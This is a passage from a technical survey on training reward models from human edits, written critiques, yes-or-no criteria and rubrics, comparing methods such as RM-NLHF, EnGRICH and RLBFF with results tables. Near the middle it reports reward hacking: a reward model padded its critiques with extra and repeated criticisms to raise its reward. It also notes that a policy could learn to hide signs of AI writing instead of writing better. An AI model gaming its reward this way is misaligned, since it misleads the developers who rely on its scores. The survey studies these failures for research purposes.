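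CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses on each kind of pair and kept the one that worked best on validation data. DPO sometimes failed catastrophically on the stepwise edits. APO-down worked best for all the pairs made from rewrites, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had found that training with it on GPT-4-turbo's revisions made their policy worse. The results probably differ because GPT-4-turbo's revisions were much better than the policy's usual answers, while Llama's rewrites of its own answers were not. Many of the preferred versions in the stepwise pairs also still contained flaws that the annotator had marked.

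### Separate models for comments and edits

Once a developer has enough human comments, a model can learn to write them. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected comments from over 7,000 annotators on 81,642 answers. Three to five people each wrote 2 to 10 sentences about an answer, starting with how helpful it was. The researchers kept the three comments that agreed most about helpfulness and sent them to other annotators, who edited the answer. The final set contains 14,461 edited answers and excludes those that were already perfect or needed a complete rewrite.

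The researchers trained one model to write comments and another to make edits. At first, the edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments identified clear problems. Human editors keep most of the original words, so a model trained to imitate them can predict most of the tokens correctly by copying the answer.

To fix this, the researchers trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs of edits. In each pair, the preferred edit acted on the comments, and the rejected one either ignored them or changed nothing. Reinforcement learning against this reward model stopped the copying. Because the edits in each pair differ in how well they follow the comments, the reward model could favor an edit that acts on bad advice.

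The two models improve answers at inference time. The policy writes a draft, the feedback model comments on it, and the edit model revises it. The table shows the results for a 70-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaEval, which has mostly simple prompts, and Arena Hard, which has difficult ones.

| System | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Policy comments on and edits its own answers | 64.6 | 84.6 |
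| Edit model without comments | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Feedback and edit models, before reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Feedback and edit models, after reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 87.0 |

The fairest test of the comments compares the third and fourth rows, since neither of those edit models was trained with reinforcement learning. Comments lowered the score on easy prompts by 3 points and raised it on hard ones by 1.9. The Arena Hard scores have a margin of error of about ±1.5 points, so the 1.9-point gain is uncertain. Still, it makes sense that a model can improve a simple answer without advice but needs specific comments on a difficult one.

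The gains were larger when the system generated more drafts and comments and a reward model chose the best result. This raised the Arena Hard score to 91.0, compared with 88.5 for choosing the best of 16 unedited answers with similar compute. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the original policy on the edited answers, as in ILF. The policy scored 88.4 without the other two models, so it kept a good part of the improvement.

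### How much better the corrected version is

A correction does not record how much it improved the answer. With ordinary comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model can estimate the difference in quality between two answers from how often annotators disagree. But the corrected answer always counts as the winner, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, whether the edit fixed a comma or a dangerous drug dose. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no estimate of how much each edit helped. They add that some intermediate versions may be worse than the original, because a half-edited answer can be inconsistent in style or purpose.

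Scores can supply the missing information. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 of 1,282 paragraphs that language models had written and expert writers had edited. Each version had a quality score from 1 to 10. They tested the models on 4,729 judgements of which of two texts is better written, and averaged the accuracy over five datasets.

| Training data | ModernBERT-Large | Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters |
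|---|---|---|
| Pairs of original and edited text | 67.7% | 57.6% |
| Scores for each version | 73.4% | 47.9% |
| Both | 74.3% | 60.6% |

Both models did best when trained on pairs and scores together, though only the smaller ModernBERT learned much from the scores alone. ModernBERT reached 74.3%, compared with 60.5% for a general-purpose reward model that scores about 93% on RewardBench. A thousand expert edits were therefore more useful for this task than the general model's much larger set of preferences.

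Some of that accuracy comes from recognizing AI-written text. The edited version was always less machine-like, so a reward model could learn to penalize signs of AI writing instead of bad writing. ModernBERT scored 99.8% on one dataset that compares AI text with human text, but only 67.3% on pairs of human-written texts and 51.0% on judgements from the general public. A program designed only to detect AI text scored 65.0% overall. A policy trained hard against such a reward model might learn to hide the signs of AI writing without writing better.

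The reward model did help to choose among edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues had a language model produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. Nine professional writers ranked the highest-scoring version, a random edited version and the draft, which received average ranks of 1.58, 2.09 and 2.26, respectively. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts 80% of the time when the scores differed by more than 3 points, but only 55% of the time when they were within half a point. In a separate test, the researchers applied experts' edits one at a time, and the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit. This suggests that partly edited text is usually better than the original, at least when experts make the edits.

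People who edit AI drafts as part of their work are a cheaper source of corrections. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes how to use the same edits as examples to imitate or as preference pairs. These edits come without scores, and people don't always make them to fix a mistake. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which studies clinicians' changes to AI-written medical notes, warns against assuming that every edit is a good example to learn from. Text that the editor left alone is not reliably good either, for the same reasons as unmarked text in span labelling.

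## Training reward models to write critiques before they judge

A scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, has to weigh answer A's good explanation against its false temperature without writing anything down. A critique, meaning a written account of what is right and wrong in an answer, can do some of that work first. Researchers have used critiques for this purpose in three ways:

- A separate language model writes a critique of each answer, and a scalar reward model reads it as extra input.
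- The reward model writes the critique itself before it gives a score or verdict, which makes it a generative reward model.
- People write critiques, and developers reward the generative reward model for making the same points.

Only the last of these needs annotators to write anything. The other two, both from 2024, combine critiques from language models with ordinary pairwise preferences.

### Critiques as extra input

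Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, took 5,000 pairs of answers that people had compared and had a language model write a short critique of each answer. They added each critique to the end of its answer and trained a scalar reward model on the result. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin m, which is larger when the annotator thought one answer much better than the other:

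loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen + critique) − r(rejected + critique) − m))]

If two scores are 1 point apart, for example, a margin of 0.5 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.47, so training pushes the scores further apart. Because the reward model is trained with critiques in its input, the same critic also has to critique every answer that the reward model scores later.

The researchers tried six critics and three starting points for the reward model. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench with the weakest critic, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, and the strongest, GPT-4 Turbo.

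| Reward model built from | Critic | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 20.1% | 64.3% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.7% | 49.3% | 38.8% | 43.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5% | 70.0% | 62.7% | 75.0% |
| Command R | None | 38.6% | 73.9% | 75.1% | 90.3% |
| Command R | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 33.5% | 71.7% | 65.0% | 74.5% |
| Command R | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0% | 82.5% | 74.1% | 87.1% |

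Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised all four scores of the reward model built from LLaMA2-7B, while those from the weak critic lowered three of them. The weak critic lowered every score of the reward model built from Command R, which had already been trained on a large amount of preference data, and GPT-4 Turbo helped that model only on the trick questions of Chat Hard. Without critiques, the Chat scores are well below chance, so 5,000 pairs were too few to train a usable reward model for ordinary conversation.

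A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques was more accurate than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. Ye and colleagues conclude that one good critique is worth about 40 preference pairs. But GPT-4 Turbo also critiqued the test answers, so some of the accuracy comes from its judgement of those answers rather than from what the reward model learned. The researchers tried to rule this out by having Command R+ score the test answers directly from 0 to 10. It ranked only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs correctly, compared with 81.4% for a reward model given its critiques. A score so far below chance probably means that Command R+ gave most pairs equal scores and that ties counted as errors, which makes it a poor baseline. When Command R+ wrote the critiques, their advantage shrank as the number of pairs grew and had nearly vanished at 200,000.

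### Critiques that the reward model writes

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, removed the need for a separate critic in use. Their reward model keeps the layer that predicts words and gains a second output layer for the score. Training has three stages:

1. The model learns to imitate critiques by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.
2. It then writes its own critiques of the training answers, which replace the larger model's.
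3. It learns to score each answer after reading its own critique, and continues to practise writing critiques.

The loss in the third stage has two parts:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss on the scores + λ × critique loss

The critique loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the critique, and λ sets its weight. Without this term, the model could lose its ability to write critiques while it learns to score.

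Reward models that wrote a critique before judging were more accurate on RewardBench than ordinary reward models of the same size, by 4.7 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.8 points at 70 billion. In best-of-16 sampling on Arena Hard, they raised the win rate by 1.8 points at the smaller size and 0.9 points at the larger. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct labeled the better answer in every training pair and also judged the Arena Hard comparisons, so the win rates partly measure agreement with that model's judgments.

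When the researchers skipped the second stage and trained the scores on the larger model's critiques, the best-of-16 win rates fell by 3.3 and 1.6 points, to below those of the ordinary reward models. This is probably because the score layer learned to rely on excellent critiques and was then given mediocre ones. Averaging the scores from several critiques of the same answer helped a little, by up to 0.7 points on reasoning questions.

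Critic-RM, the method of Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, does without the larger model too. This matters to developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to imitate. The model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. If the answer that people preferred doesn't get the higher average score, the researchers drop the pair. For the remaining pairs, the same model either summarizes its critiques or rates them, so that only the best remain. Training then uses a loss whose balance shifts over time:

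loss = λ(t) × critique loss + (1 − λ(t)) × Bradley-Terry loss

At first λ(t) is 1 and the model is trained only to write critiques. During the last pass through the data, λ(t) falls steadily and training shifts from critiques to scores. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because a model benefits from training on many different critiques, whereas a reward model tends to overfit if it is trained on the same preferences more than once. They report accuracy 3.7% to 7.3% higher than that of standard reward models and of language models used as judges.

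The filter checks only the scores, so it can keep critiques that miss the real error. If annotators preferred answer B and the model gives B an 8 and answer A a 5, the pair stays in the training data whether the critique of A mentions the false temperature or says that A is too short. The filter also drops the pairs on which the model and the annotators disagree, even though the model can learn the most from them.

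### Right verdicts with wrong critiques

Many newer generative reward models read two answers, critique both and then give a verdict on which is better. The models in *RM-R1*, for example, write their own criteria for evaluating a conversation, or solve a mathematical problem themselves, before comparing the answers. Developers commonly train such models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict that matches the annotators' choice.

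Rewarding only the result works well in mathematics, where a faulty derivation seldom ends in the right number. But when a reward model chooses between two answers, a guess is right half the time. Suppose it writes sound critiques for 40 pairs out of 100 and always judges those pairs correctly, but writes flawed critiques for the other 60 and guesses. On average, it will get 70 pairs right, and 30 of those verdicts (43%) will come with a flawed critique. Training on verdicts alone then reinforces the 30 flawed critiques as strongly as the 40 sound ones.

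Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. They used pairs from HelpSteer3 for which annotators had explained their preferences. The critique was flawed in 26.1% of right verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% from an RM-R1 model with 7 billion parameters. On mathematical problems, the same models rarely gave right answers with invalid reasoning.

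To grade a model's critique, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the critique's core arguments (those strong enough to decide the comparison by themselves) and matched them to the core arguments in the human critique. The grade is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's arguments that match the human's) and recall (the share of the human's arguments that the model found). The researchers treat a critique as sound if its F1 is above 0.5.

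The researchers checked this grading method on only 49 critiques, which they had labelled as correct or incorrect by hand. Gemini's grades matched their labels on 45 (91.8%), and those of the cheaper GPT-5 mini on 42. Human critiques clearly help the grader, since without seeing them Gemini was right on 36 and GPT-5 mini on 24, which is no better than guessing. With so few samples, however, the 95% interval for Gemini's accuracy runs from about 81% to 97%. If its true accuracy is near 81%, grading errors could account for a good part of the 26.1%.

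The method probably also counts some good critiques as flawed. People who mark errors in the same text often pick different ones, so a reward model can identify a real problem that the annotator didn't mention and get no credit for it. The gap between 26.1% and 44.2% is therefore more informative than either figure alone, since both come from the same grader and human critiques.

### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

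Wang and colleagues call their remedy RM-NLHF, for reward modeling from natural language human feedback. It uses human critiques to reward the generative reward model as follows:

- −1 if the output doesn't follow the required format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right and the critique's F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique's F1 is above 0.5

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use a similar reward but score the critique against a list of keypoints, which are specific claims about the two answers that a good critique should make. A verifier, which is another language model, labels each keypoint as matched, missing or incorrect. If m keypoints are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, then:

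precision = m / (m + e)

recall = m / (m + u + e)

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

The reward for a correct verdict is 1 + λ × Keypoint-F1, with λ set to 0.5. Missing a keypoint adds 1 to the F1 denominator and getting it wrong adds 2, so the reward favors leaving out a point when the reward model's confidence in it is low.

Suppose an annotator prefers answer B to answer A. The annotator notes that A gives a false temperature and includes an irrelevant sentence about 1953, but also that B never explains the cause. The table shows how the two methods would reward several critiques if λ is 0.5 in each and these three points serve as both the core arguments and the keypoints.

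| Points in the critique | Verdict | Matched, missing, incorrect | F1 in RM-NLHF | Reward in RM-NLHF | Keypoint-F1 | Reward in EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False temperature; "B explains the cause" | B | 1, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| False temperature | B | 1, 2, 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| False temperature; irrelevant date | B | 2, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| All three reasons | B | 3, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
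| All three reasons and nine other points | B | 3, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| All three reasons | A | 3, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The two F1 scores differ only when the critique makes points that are not on the list. RM-NLHF then turns its score into a yes or no, while EnGRICH also distinguishes a fair critique from a good one.

Recall alone would give full marks to the critique with nine extra points. Wang and colleagues originally used recall, which had agreed best with their hand labels (46 of 49). During training, the reward model learned to write too many criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. This is reward hacking by the reward model itself, which exploited errors in the reward used to train it. F1 penalizes extra points, but in longer training runs the model repeated the same criticism many times. The researchers then told the grader to check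 for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a score of 0.

The original trick still works on Keypoint-F1, as the fifth row shows. Its precision covers only the listed keypoints, so adding other points does not lower the score, even if they are false. The EnGRICH models did not noticeably exploit this, since their critiques stayed about as long as those of models trained by other methods, but they might with longer training.

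Both methods reward the critique only when the verdict is right. One reason is that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques in Wang's measurements, so a high grade for a critique with a wrong verdict is probably the grader's mistake. Another is that a model could otherwise earn reward for plausible criticism without learning to choose the better answer. When Wang and colleagues removed this condition, average accuracy fell by about half a point, and the critiques stopped improving or got worse late in training.

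The condition is a drawback when the choice is close. In the last row of the table, a critique gets 0 even though it finds everything the annotator found but puts more weight on explaining the cause. Many people would agree with its verdict, yet it scores no better than a wild guess.

### From a few human critiques to many preferences

Few preference datasets include written reasons. RM-NLHF had human critiques for about 36,000 of its 164,000 training pairs. In a preliminary experiment, rewarding critiques on the pairs that had them and only verdicts on the rest did worse than rewarding only verdicts on every pair. The researchers attribute this to conflicting signals.

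They therefore trained another model, called MetaRM, to predict the reward from the question, the two answers and the reward model's critique. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the reward based on the human critique. On pairs without a human critique, the reward for a correct verdict is MetaRM's prediction, or 1 if the prediction is lower. A fixed MetaRM became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed during training, but updating it at every step solved this problem. The whole method made training 26% slower for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17% slower for one with 32 billion.

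MetaRM reduces a human critique to one number. Li and colleagues wanted to keep the critique's individual points, so they trained a model to write a list of keypoints. They used 60,000 preference pairs. Of these, 12,000 had human critiques from HelpSteer3, which a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, converted into lists of keypoints. The other 48,000 had only a preference and covered general assistance, mathematics, code, safety, instruction following and writing. The trained model writes keypoints from the question and the two answers alone, so it also works on pairs without human critiques.

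The keypoint writer continues to learn while the reward model trains. For each pair, the reward model writes eight critiques, the keypoint writer produces several lists, and the verifier scores all the critiques against each list. A list earns more reward if it gives better critiques higher scores:

reward for a list = average of log [1 / (1 + e^−(Keypoint-F1 of better critique − Keypoint-F1 of worse critique))]

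On the 12,000 pairs, a critique with the right verdict counts as better than one with the wrong verdict, and the human critique determines the order when verdicts are equally correct. On the other 48,000 pairs, only the verdict counts. A weaker form of the lucky-verdict problem therefore remains, because a list can earn reward for ranking a lucky critique above a careful one.

When all eight of the reward model's verdicts on a pair are wrong, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the pair. EnGRICH then gives the model one of its failed critiques, along with the keypoints and their labels but not the right verdict, and asks for a revision. If the revision reaches the right verdict and receives a reward of, for example, 1.4, the average of the eight rewards rises to 0.175. The revised critique is then 1.225 above average and the other seven are 0.175 below it, so training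 can favor the revision.

Grading critiques also helps when all eight verdicts are right. With a reward for verdicts only, the eight outputs tie and the model again learns nothing, but the outputs' Keypoint-F1 scores usually differ. Some of the improvement from grading critiques may therefore come from wasting fewer training examples, in addition to any benefit from better reasons.

After training, the reward model works alone, without the keypoint writer or the verifier.

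### Effects on accuracy

Li and colleagues trained two base models and tested them on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and collections of human judgements about creative writing. The table shows the average scores. The averages in the last four rows come from the paper's scores for each benchmark.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
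| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| EnGRICH without Keypoint-F1 in the reward | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| EnGRICH without guided revisions | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| EnGRICH with a fixed keypoint writer | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| EnGRICH with critique supervision on the 12,000 pairs only | 67.2 | 67.4 |

EnGRICH beat verdict-only training by about 3 points with both base models. On Qwen3-4B, the largest gains were on general instruction following (6.4 points) and one of the writing benchmarks (5.1 points). Quality is hard to check on these tasks, so a written explanation should help most there. The gain on RM-Bench, which relies more on checkable errors, was only 1.3 points.

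In Li's experiments, RM-NLHF hardly differed from verdict-only training and was slightly worse on Gemma3-12B. Wang's results were more favorable. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 63.4% accuracy, compared with 61.6% without the reward for critiques. (Wang's paper reports 64.8% for the full method, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) Li used only a third as many human critiques, a much smaller training set and different base models, any of which could explain the difference. Still, a gain of less than 2 points that did not appear in Li's experiments is weak evidence for grading critiques by their overall similarity to human ones.

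In the ablations, EnGRICH loses most or all of its advantage over verdict-only training if the keypoint writer stops learning once it has imitated the lists based on human critiques. The human critiques therefore seem to be a useful starting point but not enough without further training, and most of the pairs used in that training have only a preference, with no human critique.

Li and colleagues also trained with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques while keeping all 60,000 preferences, and found that accuracy improved with more critiques. However, each added critique also came with more labels from Qwen3.7-Max, which is much stronger than the models being trained. The researchers didn't test keypoints that Qwen3.7-Max had written without human help, so it's unclear whether developers need to pay people for critiques or could get similar results from a strong model.

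Grading the critiques improved them. With EnGRICH, 17.1% of Gemma3-12B's correct verdicts had a flawed critique, compared with 25.8% when the reward left out Keypoint-F1. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 28.1% and 34.2%. Other models also improved answers in mathematics, programming and general tasks more when they edited them with EnGRICH's critiques. Agreement with individual points made by humans remained low, with an F1 of about 0.19 for Gemma3-12B on a stricter measure.

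Wang and colleagues found that training also changed the vocabulary of the critiques. The model trained on verdicts alone tended to use general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while RM-NLHF's critiques more often contained words such as "unusable" and "incorrect". RM-NLHF's critiques also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the model trained on verdicts alone.

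A reward model trained to write better critiques can still score lower than a scalar model of similar size. On Wang's seven benchmarks, a scalar reward model from the Skywork series with 8 billion parameters, trained on ordinary preferences, averaged 68.7%, about 5 points more than RM-NLHF with 7 billion. The 32-billion-parameter RM-NLHF model averaged 73.0%, compared with 71.8% for a scalar model with 70 billion. These models differ in their base models and training data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that writing critiques helps mainly when the model is capable enough to write good ones. GPT-5, with no special training as a reward model, scored 74.6%.

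### Effects on policies

A reward model that compares two answers doesn't directly provide the numerical rewards that reinforcement learning needs. Both teams solved this with a tournament in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model compares them in pairs, and an answer drops out after two losses. Li's experiment used eight answers per prompt, with rewards evenly spaced from 1 for the winner to 0 for the last-place answer. A tournament of that size takes 14 or 15 comparisons, each with a written critique, whereas a scalar reward model would only output eight numbers.

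Li and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for 100 steps against different versions of the Gemma3-12B reward model. IFEval tests whether a policy follows instructions that a program can check. The other two columns show win rates on general prompts and creative writing.

| Reward model's training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
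| Verdicts only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

EnGRICH produced the best policy on all three benchmarks, and that policy was the only one in the table that improved at following checkable instructions. In creative writing, verdict-only training provided about two thirds of the improvement.

RM-NLHF did better in Wang's own policy experiment, which also lasted 100 steps. Averaged over four language-model judges, the policy trained against RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons with the policy trained against a verdict-only reward model, and lost 39.4%. Its answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result. Its lead ranged from 23.3 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge to 5.5 with Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

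A hundred steps may be too few for over-optimization to appear. Best-of-N sampling offers another test, because a reward model choosing among more answers is more likely to pick one it overrates. Wang and colleagues tried this on HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems on which the policy alone solved 77.1%. When the verdict-only reward model chose among 2, 4 and 8 answers, the success rate fell to 76.3%, 75.8% and 75.0%. With RM-NLHF, it was 77.0%, 81.0% and 86.0%. The verdict-only decline amounts to three or four problems and could be chance, but with 8 answers the two reward models were 18 problems apart.

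## Turning written feedback into yes-or-no criteria

Rewarding a reward model for its critiques requires a judge that can compare two pieces of free text. Developers can avoid needing that judge by turning each comment into yes-or-no criteria before training. For example, the comment on answer A becomes a yes for explanation of the cause and a no for both accuracy of information and relevance.

A reward model can check these criteria one at a time, and people can read them to see why an answer scored badly. Developers can also change the criteria after training, for instance to reward brevity in one product and detail in another. They cannot adjust a Bradley-Terry model this way, because training fixes the annotators' mix of priorities in its parameters.

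In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give two further reasons for this format, which they call binary flexible feedback. Reviewers usually discuss one item instead of comparing two. Yes-or-no answers also need less calibration than ratings on a five-point scale, because annotators may disagree about where "concise" ends and "very concise" begins.

### Extracting criteria from comments

The researchers started from 40,821 pairs of answers in HelpSteer3, with up to three people's comments on each answer. The conversion has four steps:

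1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the criteria that a comment applies. For each one, it quotes the supporting words and records whether the answer meets the criterion: yes, no or partially.
2. A program rejects a criterion if the quotation doesn't resemble anything in the comment, which removed 2.2% of them. In early trials without quotations, the model often invented criteria. The program also drops "helpfulness", because it is an overall verdict.
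3. The program drops criteria that the answer only partly meets (13.8%), since "partly" could mean anything from 10% to 90%.
4. It keeps a criterion only if every other annotator of that answer raised a similar one. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, and two criteria match if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 0.8. This lets "correctness" match "accuracy".

The last step cut about 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging the matching ones.

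Three volunteers then checked 126 of the extracted criteria against the comments. By majority vote, they judged 88.9% to be faithful (95% interval roughly 82% to 93%), though they agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.45). The check doesn't show whether the comments were right about the answers.

Such strict filtering probably discards many real errors, since annotators often notice different flaws. If three people each had a 30% chance of noticing the false temperature in answer A, at least one would mention it 66% of the time, but all three would only 3% of the time. The comments that kept any criteria kept 1.27 on average, which implies that about two thirds of the answers lost all of theirs.

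The criteria that remain also tend to be general. More than half of the 1,414 different criteria are a single word, and the most common words are "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance". For example, "The Everest temperature is wrong" becomes "accuracy of information: no", so the reward model has to infer which statement is false.

Wang and colleagues defend the filter as a choice of precision over coverage. They also tested similarity thresholds of 0.7, which kept 95,000 merged criteria, and 0.9, which kept 11,000. Both produced slightly less accurate reward models than 0.8. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to hard questions, the differences were 14 and 9 pairs, so the evidence for 0.8 is weak.

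### Training a model to answer yes or no

The reward model, built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reads a prompt, an answer and one criterion. It learns to predict the word "Yes" or "No". In use, its reward is:

reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

The reward is 2.2 if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 90%, 0 at 50%, and −2.2 at 10%. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, each score can therefore be interpreted on its own. The score also varies with the model's confidence, so two answers that both meet the criterion rarely get the same score, and GRPO can still learn from the difference.

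The researchers also trained a generative version, built from Qwen3-32B, that reasons about the criterion before answering. It takes over 100 times as long to score an answer.

### The comparison with a Bradley-Terry model

The baseline is a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences over the same prompts and answers. The yes-or-no model also needs a criterion at test time, and the researchers chose one for each category of test question. Two variants in the table show how much this choice matters. One was trained on only one criterion, "helpfulness", and the other was trained on many criteria but used "accuracy of information" for every test question.

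| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, Hard split | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Yes-or-no, "helpfulness" only | 79.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 | – |
| Yes-or-no, many criteria, one used in testing | 81.9 | 79.6 | 70.9 | – |
| Yes-or-no, many criteria, chosen by category | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Generative, chosen by category | 86.2 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

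The most convincing result is on the Hard split, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. Even with one criterion for every question, the yes-or-no model scores 15.4 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model there. It scores lower on the Easy split, where style favors the correct answer (85.3 compared with 89.2), as one would expect if it had learned to rely less on style.

The JudgeBench result depends much more on the choice of criteria. With a single criterion, the lead over the Bradley-Terry model shrinks from 26 pairs to 7. Some of the chosen criteria are odd, such as "ethical compliance" for reasoning problems. Small changes in wording matter too. On knowledge questions, replacing "accuracy of information" with "accuracy" raised the score from 70.1 to 74.0.

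On RM-Bench's safety questions, the criteria reveal part of the answer. The model gets "safety compliance" when it should favor a refusal and "compliance with prompt instructions" when it should favor a reply. Its safety score is 96.9 with these criteria and 92.2 without them, compared with 91.4 for the Bradley-Terry model. A developer whose questions aren't already sorted into those to refuse and those to answer wouldn't know which criterion to supply.

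The advantage also shrinks with a smaller base model. At 8 billion parameters, the yes-or-no model led by only 1.1 points on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench, though it was still 7.1 points ahead on the Hard split.

Wang and colleagues created PrincipleBench because the other two benchmarks mostly test correctness. It has 487 pairs of answers in which three annotators agreed that one meets a criterion and the other doesn't. The seven criteria include accuracy, clarity and avoiding repetition. The yes-or-no model got about ten more pairs right than the Bradley-Terry model. It did better on avoiding repetition (100% vs. 89.7%) and clarity (90.6% vs. 84.4%), but slightly worse on accuracy (89.4% vs. 91.5%).

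The Bradley-Terry model scores 89.5% without being given the criterion, so in most of these pairs, the answer that meets the criterion is probably also the better one overall. A harder test would use pairs where one answer is clearer but less accurate, with clarity as the criterion in one run and accuracy in the other.

The generative version scored lower on PrincipleBench than every scalar model tested. The researchers suspect that reasoning models focus on correctness because their earlier training rewarded little else.

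They then used the generative version to train a policy, Qwen3-32B, raising its score on Arena Hard v2 from 44.0 to 55.6. Training against the Bradley-Terry model raised it to 47.5. Only the generative model reasons, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the criteria. The scalar yes-or-no model also improved a policy, but the researchers didn't train that policy against a Bradley-Terry model for comparison.

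### A rubric for each prompt

Criteria can be much more specific if someone writes them for a single prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use rubrics of this kind, in which each criterion has a weight. A language model acts as judge and decides whether the answer meets each one. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = Σₖ wₖ × cₖ / Σₖ wₖ

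Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and cₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which are common mistakes to avoid, had a weight of 0.9. With these weights, an invented rubric for the question about boiling water gives:

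| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names lower air pressure as the cause | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| States no false figures | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Explains that water boils when its vapour pressure matches the air's | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Keeps to the question | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.7 / 2.9 = 0.59 | 1.2 / 2.9 = 0.41 |

Deleting the sentence about 1953 would raise answer A's reward to 0.69, and correcting the temperature would raise it to 0.90. Under Wu's formula, deleting the 1953 sentence lowered the reward because every true sentence earned points, whereas a rubric gives points for each criterion only once.

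With equal weights, A and B would tie at 0.5 even though each fails where the other succeeds. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) criticizes weighted sums for such ties and proposes a method from the statistics of exam scoring. The method treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence of an answer's underlying quality, and gives more influence to criteria that separate better answers from worse ones. Averaged across four test sets, it raised scores by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO. However, the method assumes that all the criteria reflect a single quality, which is doubtful when accuracy and completeness conflict.

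Pitfall criteria also reward empty answers, since an answer that says nothing would earn 0.31 just for stating no false figures. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses a formula that can subtract the weight of these criteria, so that an answer earns nothing for avoiding a mistake and loses points for making one. Answer A would then score (1.7 − 0.9) / (2.9 − 0.9), or 0.40, and B would score 0.15. This makes the scores easier to interpret but has no effect on standard GRPO, which already rescales the rewards for each prompt.

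Once a rubric exists, applying it can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on 402 prompts with expert-written criteria, in which the judge cost about $12 for 50 steps. The number of validation answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while answers became a third shorter. These results come from whichever of ten checkpoints did best on those same 81 prompts, so they probably overstate the improvement.

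### Human criteria and model-written criteria

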